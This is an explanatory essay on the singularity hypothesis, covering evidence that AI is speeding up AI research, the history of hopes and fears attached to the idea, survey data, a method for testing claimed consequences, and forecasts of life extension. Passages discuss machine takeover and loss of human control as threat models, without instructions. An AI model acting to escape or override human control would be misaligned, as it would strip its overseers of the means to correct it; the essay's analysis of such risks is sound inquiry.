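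We should expect research to double in speed early in an intelligence explosion, but also if AI gives it a one-time boost and then stops helping it go faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) explains why speed alone cannot distinguish the two. It defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections, as the strength of the feedback from better AI to research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above one, each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to replace itself, and if it is below one, the effects of each improvement die away. Extra money or chips can make progress fast while the number stays below one, and progress may at first look ordinary when the number has just passed one. The number can also fall back below one as research gets harder, which would end the explosion.

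The evidence so far supports the view that AI is speeding up AI research, which many people doubted a year ago, but it doesn't show that λ exceeds β. Showing that would require measuring, over several generations of AI, how much each one sped up work on the next and how much harder that work had become. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at whether the work is getting harder and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as the economist Noah Smith reports in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Smith also gives the opposing view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that AI research resembles mathematics, where models took about three years to go from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a famous prize problem. That comparison favors an intelligence explosion, but AI researchers often have to pay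 for large experiments, while mathematicians can check a proof without building anything.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, but he concedes that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse it. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would accelerate threefold by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR measured a different quantity at Anthropic, so the twofold speed-up there doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, but it does make 8% look low.

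People inside the industry have made bolder forecasts. In May 2026 Clark gave a chance of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even if he is right, full automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each generation could still take longer to train its successor than the one before.

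METR's November study changed some minds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its estimates. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under a half, and warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as likely when it is only possible.

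The premises are only about the ability of machines to improve machines, not about ageing, prices or hostility. Good's claim that the machine would be our last invention depends on its being docile, but the argument for the explosion does not.

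## How the hopes and fears became attached to the hypothesis

The popular expectations have histories separate from Good's argument. The fear of machine rule developed alongside the idea of machines that improve. The hope of living forever came mainly from people who already wanted to defeat death and came to see the singularity as a way to do it. The expectation that money will end has the least history of the three, and seems to have grown out of older hopes and fears about machines that do people's work.

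### Before the hypothesis

After René Descartes died in 1650, people began telling a story about his daughter Francine, who had died of scarlet fever at the age of five. In the story, the grieving Descartes has a clockwork Francine made and takes it on a voyage to Sweden. Suspicious sailors force open the casket, the mechanical child sits up, and they throw it overboard. The story is probably false, but *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) uses it to illustrate mixed feelings about human-like machines that go back nearly three thousand years. Makers hope to overcome a natural limit, in this case death, and other people find the result horrifying.

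An early example of these hopes and fears is in the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus forges golden handmaidens that can think and speak. In a later Greek epic, the bronze giant Talos patrols Crete and throws boulders at invaders. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot", the robots rebel and destroy their makers.

The fear of takeover became attached to the idea of improving machines in the nineteenth century. The novelist Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) raised the prospect that people would become servants to machines that evolve. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) reviewed 150 years of writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, and found that the most prominent theme was the fear that they would displace us as the dominant intelligent species. Most of the writers thought machines would inevitably evolve to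 be ever more intelligent, though some imagined an alliance with them. Good's intelligence explosion is essentially a faster version of this process, with deliberate design in place of evolution. People had worried about domination by machines for a century before he wrote, in much the same literature that gave rise to the loop.

When electronic computers arrived in the 1940s, newspapers quickly took up these fears. According to an article on the Oxford University Press blog (2018), reporters warned that people might become "degenerate serfs" or die out as victims of "their own brain products", and that thinking machines would make many essential workers redundant. The press found a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

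The hope of escaping death had a separate programme. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), Robert Ettinger proposed freezing the dead until medicine could revive them, a practice now called cryonics. His plan relied on future doctors and did not need a machine that designs better machines.

### What Vinge contributed

Vinge thought that Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences", which Vinge took up in his 1993 paper. In the abstract, he predicted that within thirty years we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He was more careful in the body of the paper, where he called physical extinction "one possibility" and used the ways people treat animals to consider what worse ones there might be. He suggested that larger minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components,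 some of them doing nothing but signal processing.

Vinge raised the prospect of immortality in a passage supposing that we could tailor the singularity to "our most extravagant hopes". In that best case, he wrote, people would become their own successors and could live forever, or at least for as long as the universe could be made to last. But he added that a mind that stayed the same size would end up repeating itself like a tape loop, and one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had been.

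His most definite predictions were about work. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs as the singularity approached, finally fulfilling the old predictions of "*true* technological unemployment," but he did not discuss the end of money.

Vinge mentioned extinction as a possibility, endless life as something achievable if everything went well, and unemployment as a symptom that would appear before the singularity. A reader who remembers only that the paper covers all three will credit him with much stronger predictions than he made. His sources may also have encouraged this misreading. Nine of the thirty items in his numbered list of sources are works of fiction, including Frank Herbert's *Dune* and two of his own stories. He used them openly as illustrations, but they put science fiction alongside forecasts in the paper that gave the singularity its modern form.

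### People who already wanted to live forever

The roboticist Hans Moravec had combined endless life with the displacement of humanity in *Mind Children* (1988). He described mind uploading, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the copy thinks as the person did. He also cheerfully expected intelligent machines, the children of his title, to succeed us. Vinge cited the book for its figures on computer hardware, not for uploading.

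In the same year the philosopher Max More and his collaborators published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, which became the centre of the Extropian movement. More had joined the cryonics company Alcor in 1986 and helped to set up the first cryonics organisation in Europe. The magazine covered artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, life extension and mind uploading together, and many of its readers expected to live indefinitely, or to be frozen and later revived if they died too soon. In 1991, two years before Vinge's paper, an Extropian named Mark Potts defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Vinge had already written about the idea in the magazine *Omni* in 1983.

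The Extropians' contribution was more social than intellectual. People who had signed up to be frozen after death and people who thought about machine intelligence now read the same magazine and wrote to the same email list. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity by email with Vinge and Yudkowsky, and the programmer Hal Finney opened by asking whether people could understand posthumans at all. The analogy that a posthuman will be to us as we are to an insect was, he wrote, "attractive". This is the event horizon claim, which has no bearing on whether anyone will live forever. But Finney was interested in both subjects, and had already arranged to be frozen himself. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, after its board declared its mission "essentially completed".

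Yudkowsky's early career shows how quickly hope could turn to fear. In 2000 he wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which describes the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that would benefit the world and that people should work towards. He also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and at first wanted to bring the singularity on sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence, and the institute turned to the problem of making a highly intelligent machine friendly. From 2006 to 2012 the institute, the main organisation warning about superintelligence, ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about superintelligence, spoke there in the first year.

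### Kurzweil's definition

Kurzweil made the consequences of the singularity part of its definition. *The Singularity Is Near*, subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*, defines it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil adds that it will transform the concepts that give our lives meaning, "from our business models to the cycle of human life, including death itself". He calls the period neither utopian nor dystopian, but by his definition a singularity that left death and business unchanged would hardly count as one. He would not see this as attaching consequences to a separate hypothesis, since he thinks the singularity consists of people merging with their technology.

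Doubting that ageing will ever be cured is a reason to reject Kurzweil's version of the singularity, but not the core hypothesis.

The press took up Kurzweil's version in its strongest form. In February 2011 TIME ran a long article about him and the singularity under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Kurzweil had predicted the singularity for 2045, so the headline writer treated the singularity and immortality as the same event. A website that collects Kurzweil's writings also republishes Vinge's paper, under the title *What is the Singularity?*, so visitors who start there find the two men's different ideas under the same name.

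Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California to prepare leaders for accelerating change. Its name therefore linked the word "singularity" to technological progress in general, which corresponds to Yudkowsky's accelerating change school without the idea of better-than-human minds.

### The films

The films that supplied the images of machine rule mostly left out the hypothesis. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. In *The Matrix* (1999), intelligent machines farm humans whose minds live in a simulated world. The films show the war and its aftermath but explain little about how the machines became so capable.

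Films helped define what the fear is about. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or its loss, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Filmmakers also have practical reasons to give an AI a body, since an actor can play a robot, and audiences can follow an actor more easily than a program that redesigns itself overnight in a data centre.

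Scientists also drew on film. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used *Transcendence* as the occasion for a newspaper article on AI. They wrote that nobody can predict what we might achieve with magnified intelligence, but that ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. These hopes resemble those for immortality or a world without money, but are more modest.

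Eden reports that writers on the hypothesis mostly reject the film version of the fear, which the public had by then been watching for thirty years in the form of Skynet. They attribute the danger to indifference, of the kind people show towards less intelligent species, and regard spontaneous hatred as a human trait that we project onto machines.

### Sorting the hopes and fears

Cave and Dihal made the best-known attempt to put this material in order, in an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. They surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what the writers hoped and feared from intelligent machines into four pairs. In each pair, a hope turns into a fear when it goes too far or when people lose control:

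- People hope for *immortality*, and fear *inhumanity*, the loss of their identity as they become more machine than human.
- They hope for *ease*, meaning freedom from drudgery, and fear *obsolescence*, when nobody needs their work.
- They hope for *gratification*, including perfect companionship, and fear *alienation* from one another.
- They hope for *dominance* over their enemies, and fear an *uprising* by the machines that gave it to them.

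The pairs of hopes and fears explain why optimists and pessimists so often seem to describe the same future. A machine that can do all our work would make both ease and obsolescence possible. Cave and Dihal made a similar point about robots in 2018, tracing the fear of revolt to our wish for beings that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

The catalogue covers only works from the English-speaking West, and another pair of readers could have sorted them differently. It also cannot show how many people believe the stories. Its categories are for intelligent machines in general, so they only partly fit the singularity. Immortality is one of the categories and machine domination is close to another, uprising, but the end of money has no category of its own. It falls somewhere between ease and obsolescence, depending on whether people without jobs still receive goods.

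### What the British public believed

Cave and Dihal then tested the scheme on the public with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. *Scary Robots*, published in 2019, reports their survey of 1,078 members of an online panel, weighted to represent the UK population. The survey came before ChatGPT, so its figures are now dated. The 85% who had heard of AI read one statement for each hope and fear, in random order. They rated their feelings about each statement and its likelihood on ten-point scales, and the researchers counted only the top three and bottom three points on each scale.

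| Label | What the statement said AI might do | Had heard it | Excited / concerned | Likely / unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 25% / 21% | 19% / 28% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 8% / 38% | 12% / 30% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53% | 29% / 13% | 48% / 5% |
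| Obsolescence | Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% / 51% | 35% / 12% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% / 30% | 18% / 26% |
| Alienation | Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 8% / 51% | 18% / 25% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% / 34% | 42% / 7% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% / 45% | 30% / 16% |

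Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The other two supposed hopes, gratification and dominance, worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues take this as a sign that people look past the cheerful wording to the underlying scenario, and they may well be right. They also say that people had heard of each hope about as often as its matching fear, which they see as some support for the pairs. That is true for ease and obsolescence, but uprising was better known than dominance by 14 points, and four pairs are too few to show much.

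The wording of the statements matters more than their labels. The "uprising" statement is that computers might become more powerful than us, with no mention of a revolt. If "powerful" means "capable", this is close to the end point of the core hypothesis. The 30% who thought it likely may have been picturing a machine revolt or just much better computers. The immortality statement is as strong as its label suggests, and more people rejected it than accepted it. On these figures, the British public found the end point of the hypothesis more believable than its most famous promise, immortality. The survey did not ask about money, and none of the statements mentions a singularity.

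The survey is also the best place to look for the influence of film, but it offers little evidence either way. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and *The Terminator* came up twice, but people can pick up an image without naming its source.

The researchers acknowledge a design mistake, visible in the table. They meant obsolescence to be about jobs and alienation to be about relationships, but the obsolescence statement covers both, so the 51% who were concerned by it may not have been thinking of work. They also warn against extending the results to other countries, since people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend.

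### The singularity as a religious idea

Some scholars attribute the appeal of these expectations to their resemblance to religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found in both a discontent with the present world, confidence that it will soon be transformed, and the promise of a new realm where people have better bodies. In the AI version, the new realm is virtual and the better body may be a program.

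Oliver Krüger's *Virtual Immortality* (German edition 2004, revised English edition 2021) traces the ideas of Moravec, Kurzweil and others through Enlightenment beliefs about progress, Christian teaching about the last things, and the "Omega Point", the state towards which the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought the universe was evolving. Krüger also discusses the money to be made from selling visions of the future. He stops short of calling the movement a religion. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot's chapter *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* takes up the same question about the hope of surviving as software.

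Some of the evidence for this reading comes from the founders. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods", wrote that one of his wishes might be to become one of them, and closed his paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our understanding. Wendland (2022), in *Are machines allowed to (be able to) think?*, a speech for a Catholic convention, recalls the Way of the Future, a short-lived Californian church whose deity was to be an artificial intelligence. Wendland also describes a popular belief, much like the idea of a day of judgement, that a superintelligence might remove humanity as a punishment for our shameful behaviour.

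The religious reading explains much of the social history of the hypothesis. It accounts for the prominence of immortality, which is not part of Good's argument, and for how easily a claim about research became a movement with a name for its believers. It explains the fears less well. In the Jewish and Christian apocalypse, some people are usually saved, which extinction rules out, and Butler's worry that humans would become servants to machines owes more to Darwin than to scripture. The end of money fits only loosely, as one more feature of paradise.

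Parallels between singularity writing and religion are also weaker evidence of religious origins than the lines of influence Krüger traces, because anyone who writes about the end of death will sound somewhat religious, whatever they have been reading. Even a complete line of influence would leave open whether λ exceeds β, because people can come to a true belief for religious reasons. Kurzweil rejects the religious reading and says his forecasts rest on data about the exponential growth of computing. Critics who call the singularity "the rapture for nerds" go beyond Krüger's claim, since they treat the origin of the idea as a reason to think it false.

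## How to tell whether a consequence follows

The history of an expectation cannot settle whether it follows from the core hypothesis. People wanted to live forever long before Good wrote, and a singularity might still be what lets them do it. To find out, we have to ask what else would have to be true for the hypothesis to lead to the consequence. This can be done in four steps:

1. State the core hypothesis and nothing more: minds improved by technology will speed up the improvement of minds until they far exceed the best human minds.
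2. Look for a coherent story in which the hypothesis is true and the consequence is false. If there is no such story, the consequence is *entailed*.
3. If there is one, list the bridging premises, meaning the extra assumptions that would exclude every story of that kind.
4. Ask whether those premises would produce the consequence even if the hypothesis were false. If they would, the consequence is *independent* of the hypothesis. If they need the hypothesis as well, it is *conditional*.

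The claim that a singularity would make electricity much cheaper does not follow from the hypothesis alone. Machines could become far better than people at designing machines, and companies could build so many data centres to run them that the price of power doubles. The claim follows only if we also assume that a much cheaper way of generating power exists, that the new minds look for it and find it, that people build the plants, and that demand does not use up the savings. The new minds could not find the method unless superhuman minds existed, so the verdict is *conditional*. Ordinary engineers might also make power cheaper, but a consequence is not independent just because it could come about in another way.

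Suppose someone says that the world's population will stop growing after a singularity, and gives falling birth rates as the reason. If birth rates fall far enough and stay low, population growth will end even without thinking machines, so the verdict is *independent*.

The procedure is easy to abuse without limits on what counts as a premise or a story. Anyone can connect the hypothesis to any consequence by adding a premise that asserts the connection, such as "if there is a singularity, electricity will be cheap", so a bridging premise has to be something we could argue for without already believing the consequence. A story only has to be coherent. Whether it is far-fetched matters a great deal when we judge how probable the consequence is, but even a far-fetched story shows that the hypothesis does not entail the consequence.

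A story can also seem coherent but contain a hidden contradiction. A story about a mathematician who finds the largest prime number sounds fine until one learns Euclid's proof that there isn't one. The verdicts are provisional for the same reason, since someone might one day prove that all sufficiently able minds must behave in a certain way, and some consequences that now look conditional would turn out to be entailed.

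A conditional claim can still be likely. A dropped glass breaks only if the floor is hard, but most floors are. Most interesting claims about the singularity have to be conditional, because the hypothesis only concerns how able minds become and how they get there. How likely such a claim is depends on its bridging premises, which people tend to judge badly when they meet them in a good story.

### Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

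The conjunction rule is that two things cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because A holds in every case where A and B both hold. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this perhaps the most basic law of probability and showed that people routinely break it.

The two psychologists' best-known experiment concerns an imaginary woman called Linda, who is outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In one version, participants had to say which is more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. According to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), 85% chose the second. It cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank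 teller.

The two psychologists found similar error rates in several other versions. In one form of the problem, reprinted in Rapaport's *Introduction to Cognitive Science* (2007), the two statements are less conspicuous because they are in a list of eight, with others such as "Linda works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes."

Perhaps participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Collins quotes a reply to this objection in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which each participant ranked five statements that included only one of the two, so nobody could read one as a contrast to the other. The feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Only 86 people took part, but the result is difficult to explain as a misreading. Other critics object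 that a rule of logic is too narrow a standard for judging people's answers. That may excuse the participants, but a forecaster who relies on the same intuition will still get the probabilities wrong.

People make this mistake because they judge how well a statement fits the description. "Feminist" fits Linda much better than "bank teller" does, so adding it makes the statement more convincing, although it cannot make it more probable. Vivid details probably make stories about the singularity more convincing in the same way. A world where nobody dies is easier to picture than shrinking intervals between generations of minds. TIME's 2011 headline about 2045 and immortality is more vivid than the core hypothesis, but a singularity in 2045 together with the end of death cannot be more probable than a singularity at any date, with or without the end of death.

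Vinge noticed a similar effect in 1998, when he replied to an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge wrote that he wanted to agree, but noted that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims about themselves, whether or not they were true. He added that sometimes both claims are true.

Even premises that look safe can together leave considerable doubt. Suppose the hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true and a consequence needs three bridging premises, each with an 80% chance of holding if everything before it holds. The chance that the hypothesis and all three premises are true is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 15%. With six such premises it is about 8%. These figures apply only to the chance that the consequence comes about in this way. The consequence may be more probable than the hypothesis, as the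 end of population growth presumably is, because it can happen for other reasons.

### What a failed consequence does to the hypothesis

Suppose someone gives the core hypothesis a 30% chance, so that it is true in 300 of 1,000 equally likely futures. If the hypothesis entails a supposed consequence, that consequence holds in all 300. Learning that the consequence is false would then rule out all 300, and the probability of the hypothesis would fall to zero.

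If the hypothesis is true in 300 of 1,000 possible futures, its probability is 30%. If a consequence has a 40% chance of holding when the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance when it is false, it fails in 180 of those 300 futures and in 665 of the other 700. The hypothesis is therefore true in 180 of the 845 futures where the consequence fails, or about 21%. If the chances are 10% and 5%, the consequence fails in 270 and 665 futures, and the probability of the hypothesis falls only to about 29%.

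In general, if *h* is the starting probability of the hypothesis, *p* the chance of the consequence if the hypothesis is true, and *q* its chance if the hypothesis is false, the probability after a failure is

*h*(1−*p*) / [*h*(1−*p*) + (1−*h*)(1−*q*)]

The table applies this to a starting probability of 30%. The inputs are invented for illustration.

| Chance of the consequence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Hypothesis after the consequence fails | Hypothesis after the consequence holds |
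|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (entailed) | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| 90% | 5% | 4% | 89% |
| 40% | 5% | 21% | 77% |
| 10% | 5% | 29% | 46% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |

Calling a failed consequence "merely conditional" does little by itself to defend a hypothesis. When the bridging premises are nearly certain, as in the 90% row, the failure is almost as damaging as a refutation. A defender has to show that the premises were doubtful, and preferably should have done so before the consequence failed.

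The table also shows that when a consequence is unlikely, the hypothesis's probability can change more if the consequence occurs than if it doesn't. For a consequence with a 40% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, the probability falls by nine percentage points if the consequence doesn't occur but rises by 47 if it does, because it would be so surprising if the hypothesis were false.

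The formula assumes that we learn that the consequence failed but not why. Often we do know why, and then the formula can mislead. In the cheap electricity example, suppose that a much cheaper way of generating power exists in half of all futures, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If physicists then prove that no such method exists, the prediction of cheap electricity fails because the proof refutes a bridging premise. But the proof removes half of the 300 futures where the hypothesis is true and half of the 700 where it is false, leaving 150 and 350, so the probability of the hypothesis is still 30%.

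We also can't easily tell when a consequence has failed, because the core hypothesis has no date. Expensive electricity in 2040 would not refute a claim about what happens after superintelligence. If superintelligence had arrived through the loop and electricity were still expensive, we would already know that the hypothesis was true, so the price could not count against it. Claims with dates are easier to test. If greater-than-human intelligence has not arrived by 2030, that will count against Vinge's forecast, but much less against the hypothesis.

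### The event horizon as an objection

All this assumes that people can reason about a world that contains superhuman minds, and the event horizon claim is that they cannot. If that is right, nobody can derive the end of death, the end of money or the rule of machines from the hypothesis. But it would also undermine every other forecast about the period, including Vinge's own prediction that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

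If the event horizon claim is true in its strong form, it mainly causes a problem for conditional consequences, because we can list their bridging premises but can't tell how probable they are. It doesn't affect entailed consequences, which follow from the meaning of the hypothesis and don't require a forecast. Ignorance also makes the verdict *entailed* harder to reach, since the less we know about a future, the easier it is to find a coherent story in which a given consequence fails.

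In 1998 Robin Hanson arranged a debate about Vinge's ideas, and this claim became its main subject. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic critically, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September. Good was invited but was not one of the thirteen.

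Vinge noted in his reply that people usually doubted that anyone could make a machine equal to a human mind, but these commentators were more likely to doubt his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had compared us to goldfish, which have no idea what people are doing. Hanson answered that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, so we should be able to understand a better mind at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only reasons for an intuition that it was wrong.

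In the email discussion, Hal Finney and colleagues made a similar comparison, between people and insects. Finney pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing about us but avoids large animals, which is a sensible way to treat people who might want to catch it. He concluded that we might also predict a few simple things about posthumans, at a level that matters to us, while most of their mental life remained beyond us.

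Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, questioned what "unpredictable" means. He argued that prediction doesn't require certainty, only grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. We also know of limits that very probably apply to any mind, such as the impossibility of sending signals faster than light. Vinge accepted that some clearly stated goals would be out of reach even for superhuman minds.

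Nick Bostrom objected that if the future after a singularity were completely unknowable, we would have no reason to try to bring about a good one, because we could not tell which of our actions would help. This shows that the claim would be very inconvenient if true, but not that it is false. But Vinge did not act as though he believed the future was completely unknowable. He wrote that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the transition were slow, it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so".

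Vinge defended as "very credible" the milder claim that progress driven by superhuman minds will be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson was mostly satisfied with this, and argued in *Singularity* (1998) that the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that a billion more years of technology might produce a world we can hardly imagine, but Vinge thought it likely that this much change would happen within a few years.

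Vinge then told the email list that his claims left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson, who had wanted a more specific claim to criticise, gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". But Vinge's answer is consistent with leaving the consequences out of the core hypothesis, since he did not think his own version determined them either.

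Vinge never quite abandoned the strong claim. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which he said he held the event-horizon view more firmly than most people. He allowed that the point might be moot if people themselves became smarter along the way. He also recalled Hans Moravec telling him in 1982 that the change would be smooth and intelligible to anyone taking part, and that Moravec intended to "ride that curve". Moravec may be right, but what participants understand then will be of little help to anyone making a forecast now.

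The milder claim is plausible, and it should reduce our confidence in some bridging premises more than in others. We can use existing science to judge whether something is physically possible. Our judgments about what governments and companies will do with the early systems are less reliable, about as good as our judgments about politics in general. Vinge's claim applies directly to premises about what superhuman minds will want or decide, so forecasts that depend on those premises deserve the most suspicion.

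Listing the premises can still be useful. Mitchell Porter, one of the thirteen, suggested identifying the assumptions on which the various singularity scenarios differ and exploring each combination as a scenario. Vinge liked the idea and joked that almost every combination would have stories in it for a science-fiction writer.

### Four modest consequences

Some consequences of the singularity are much less exciting than the popular expectations, and they are useful for trying out the procedure.

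**People are no longer the best problem-solvers.** The hypothesis entails this, as long as "people" means people whose minds technology hasn't improved. If we remained the best at most intellectual tasks, the hypothesis would be false. If the loop runs through enhancement, the best problem-solvers may be enhanced humans. Even ordinary people might stay better at a few tasks, because a superintelligence need not be better at all of them. The consequence is only about ability, so a company might own a superhuman problem-solver and hardly use it.

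The singularity hypothesis entails that research on minds speeds up, because that speed-up is part of the hypothesis. Observing faster research does not prove the hypothesis, though. METR, for example, found a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. If we generously assume that the hypothesis guaranteed a speed-up like this about now, and that there was a 60% chance of one even if the hypothesis were false, the finding would raise the hypothesis's probability from 30% to about 42%. It would be much stronger evidence if such a speed-up were very unlikely without the hypothesis.

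Other research would speed up only if the new minds worked on the subject and a shortage of good thinking had been holding it back. Max More argued in the 1998 debate that even very fast minds would have to run experiments and wait for the results. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, although better minds might design a better trial or find a way to do without one. Hanson also pointed out that computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of economic progress. Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers had so far been too weak to make much difference. Hanson was right that this leaves the size of the eventual effect unknown, but his evidence doesn't rule out a threshold.

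**Superior ability no longer guarantees human control.** This also follows, almost immediately, from the first consequence. People control livestock and machinery partly because neither can outthink them. If the hypothesis is true, there will be minds that can outthink us, and people will need something else to stay in charge of them, such as the law, an off switch, or the way their makers shaped their goals.

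This differs from the claim that people will *lose* control, which is conditional. People with less ability often direct people with more. Patients can dismiss surgeons who know far more medicine, and ministers give orders to generals who know far more about war. These arrangements may be a poor guide, though, because courts, police and voters of roughly equal ability back them. Vinge thought that a machine such as Good described would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. But rabbits did not build people or have any say in what people want, so the comparison leaves out the main reason to think control might last.

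**A break in human affairs**, the singularity in Ulam's sense, depends on deployment, meaning whether and how people put the new minds to work. A government could keep its superintelligence in a guarded building and let it work only on better versions of itself and on pure mathematics. The core hypothesis would then be true, yet most people's lives would go on much as before. To rule out this case, we have to assume that the new minds act on the world outside research, on a large scale, and faster than institutions can adapt.

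Participants in the 1998 debate disagreed about the last assumption. Max More expected any superintelligence to need money and the cooperation of people and organisations, and so to move at roughly their pace. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to appear. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford thought that those who raced ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge disagreed with both. He expected superhuman minds to build their own infrastructure soon, and new technology to be so much better and so easy to install that even people with huge investments in the old kind would have to adopt it. Much therefore depends on how long the new minds would need us, which the hypothesis doesn't specify.

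Finney imagined a middle course, in which ideas leave the laboratories much faster than society can absorb them, and some people push ahead while others hang back. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which people can absorb change has long limited growth. If he is right, faster research might only add to the backlog of unused ideas.

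A break could also happen without the core hypothesis, since millions of merely competent programs might transform working life, but that break would depend on different premises. Superhuman minds would be a stronger reason to expect a break, and probably a larger one, provided that people let them act in the outside world.

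## Would a singularity bring immortality?

People who say that a singularity would make us immortal may mean any of four things. The most modest is a longer healthy life, in which people still age, but later or more slowly. The second is an end to ageing, after which an eighty-year-old would be no more likely to die than a young adult. The journalist Bryan Appleyard, quoted in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, calls this being "medically immortal" and points out that we could still be killed. The third is survival as an uploaded mind, a working copy of a person's brain in a computer. The fourth and strongest is never dying of anything. TIME's headline about 2045 suggests that we would never die, but nearly all the available evidence is about longer healthy lives.

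### What Kurzweil and Amodei forecast

Kurzweil predicts *longevity escape velocity* rather than immortality. At that point, medicine would advance fast enough to add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. When the host of Science Friday reminded him that he had once imagined people living forever, he answered, "That's not exactly what I'm saying." In October 2025 he told an audience at MIT that escape velocity would arrive by roughly 2032, according to MIT News, and he has since kept to that date. He expects accidents, violence and disasters to go on killing people, Ynetnews reports. His personal ambition goes further. Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) describes his goal as not dying at all.

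He is optimistic because he thinks biology is turning into a computing problem. AI systems could screen millions of molecules where a laboratory can test only a few, and he expects simulated "digital trials" to replace trials on people.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more detailed case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that biology is short of talent. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and guesses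 that they could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. That would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

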